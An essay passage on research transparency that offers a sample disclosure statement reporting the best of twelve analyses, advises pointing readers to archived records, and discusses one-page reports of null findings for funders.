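> We gave students and retired adults three tests: word recall, digit recall and reading comprehension. We analysed each test in each group with and without the participants who failed an attention check, for twelve analyses in all. We did not choose one in advance, and we report the one with the smallest p-value, a gain of 4.0 points with p = 0.03. The other eleven estimates ranged from −1.1 to 2.9 points, and the median of all twelve was about half a point. The p-value is not adjusted for our choice, and the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction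 for twelve tests. We have run no other studies of this exercise. Our data, code, dated log and all twelve results are in the public archive listed at the end of this paper.

A reader can read this statement in about a minute and learn that the 4 points are the best of twelve results, most of them much smaller. The statement doesn't prove that the exercise is useless, and the team can still argue that it helps older people remember words. But the team would have to argue this openly, and would probably propose a new study to test it.

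The disclosure should fit how the team worked. A team that followed a plan could write, "We fixed this analysis before collecting data and ran no others." A team that ran one test after looking at the averages should say so, because "we ran one analysis" would be true but misleading. Researchers who have lost count of their analyses can give a rough figure, such as "at least twelve".

Authors can omit things from a statement as easily as from a log, so the statement should point to the archived record. Most readers will never open the record, but a critic or an AI agent can compare the statement with it, and a team that wants to repeat the study can look up the dead ends.

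A statement in a paper can't cover studies that never become papers. For those, Curry and colleagues suggest that funders try requiring a one-page report of null findings, linked to a registry that reviewers can consult when the researchers next apply for funding. One page takes much less work than an article, and the researchers would have a reason to write it even if no journal would publish the result.
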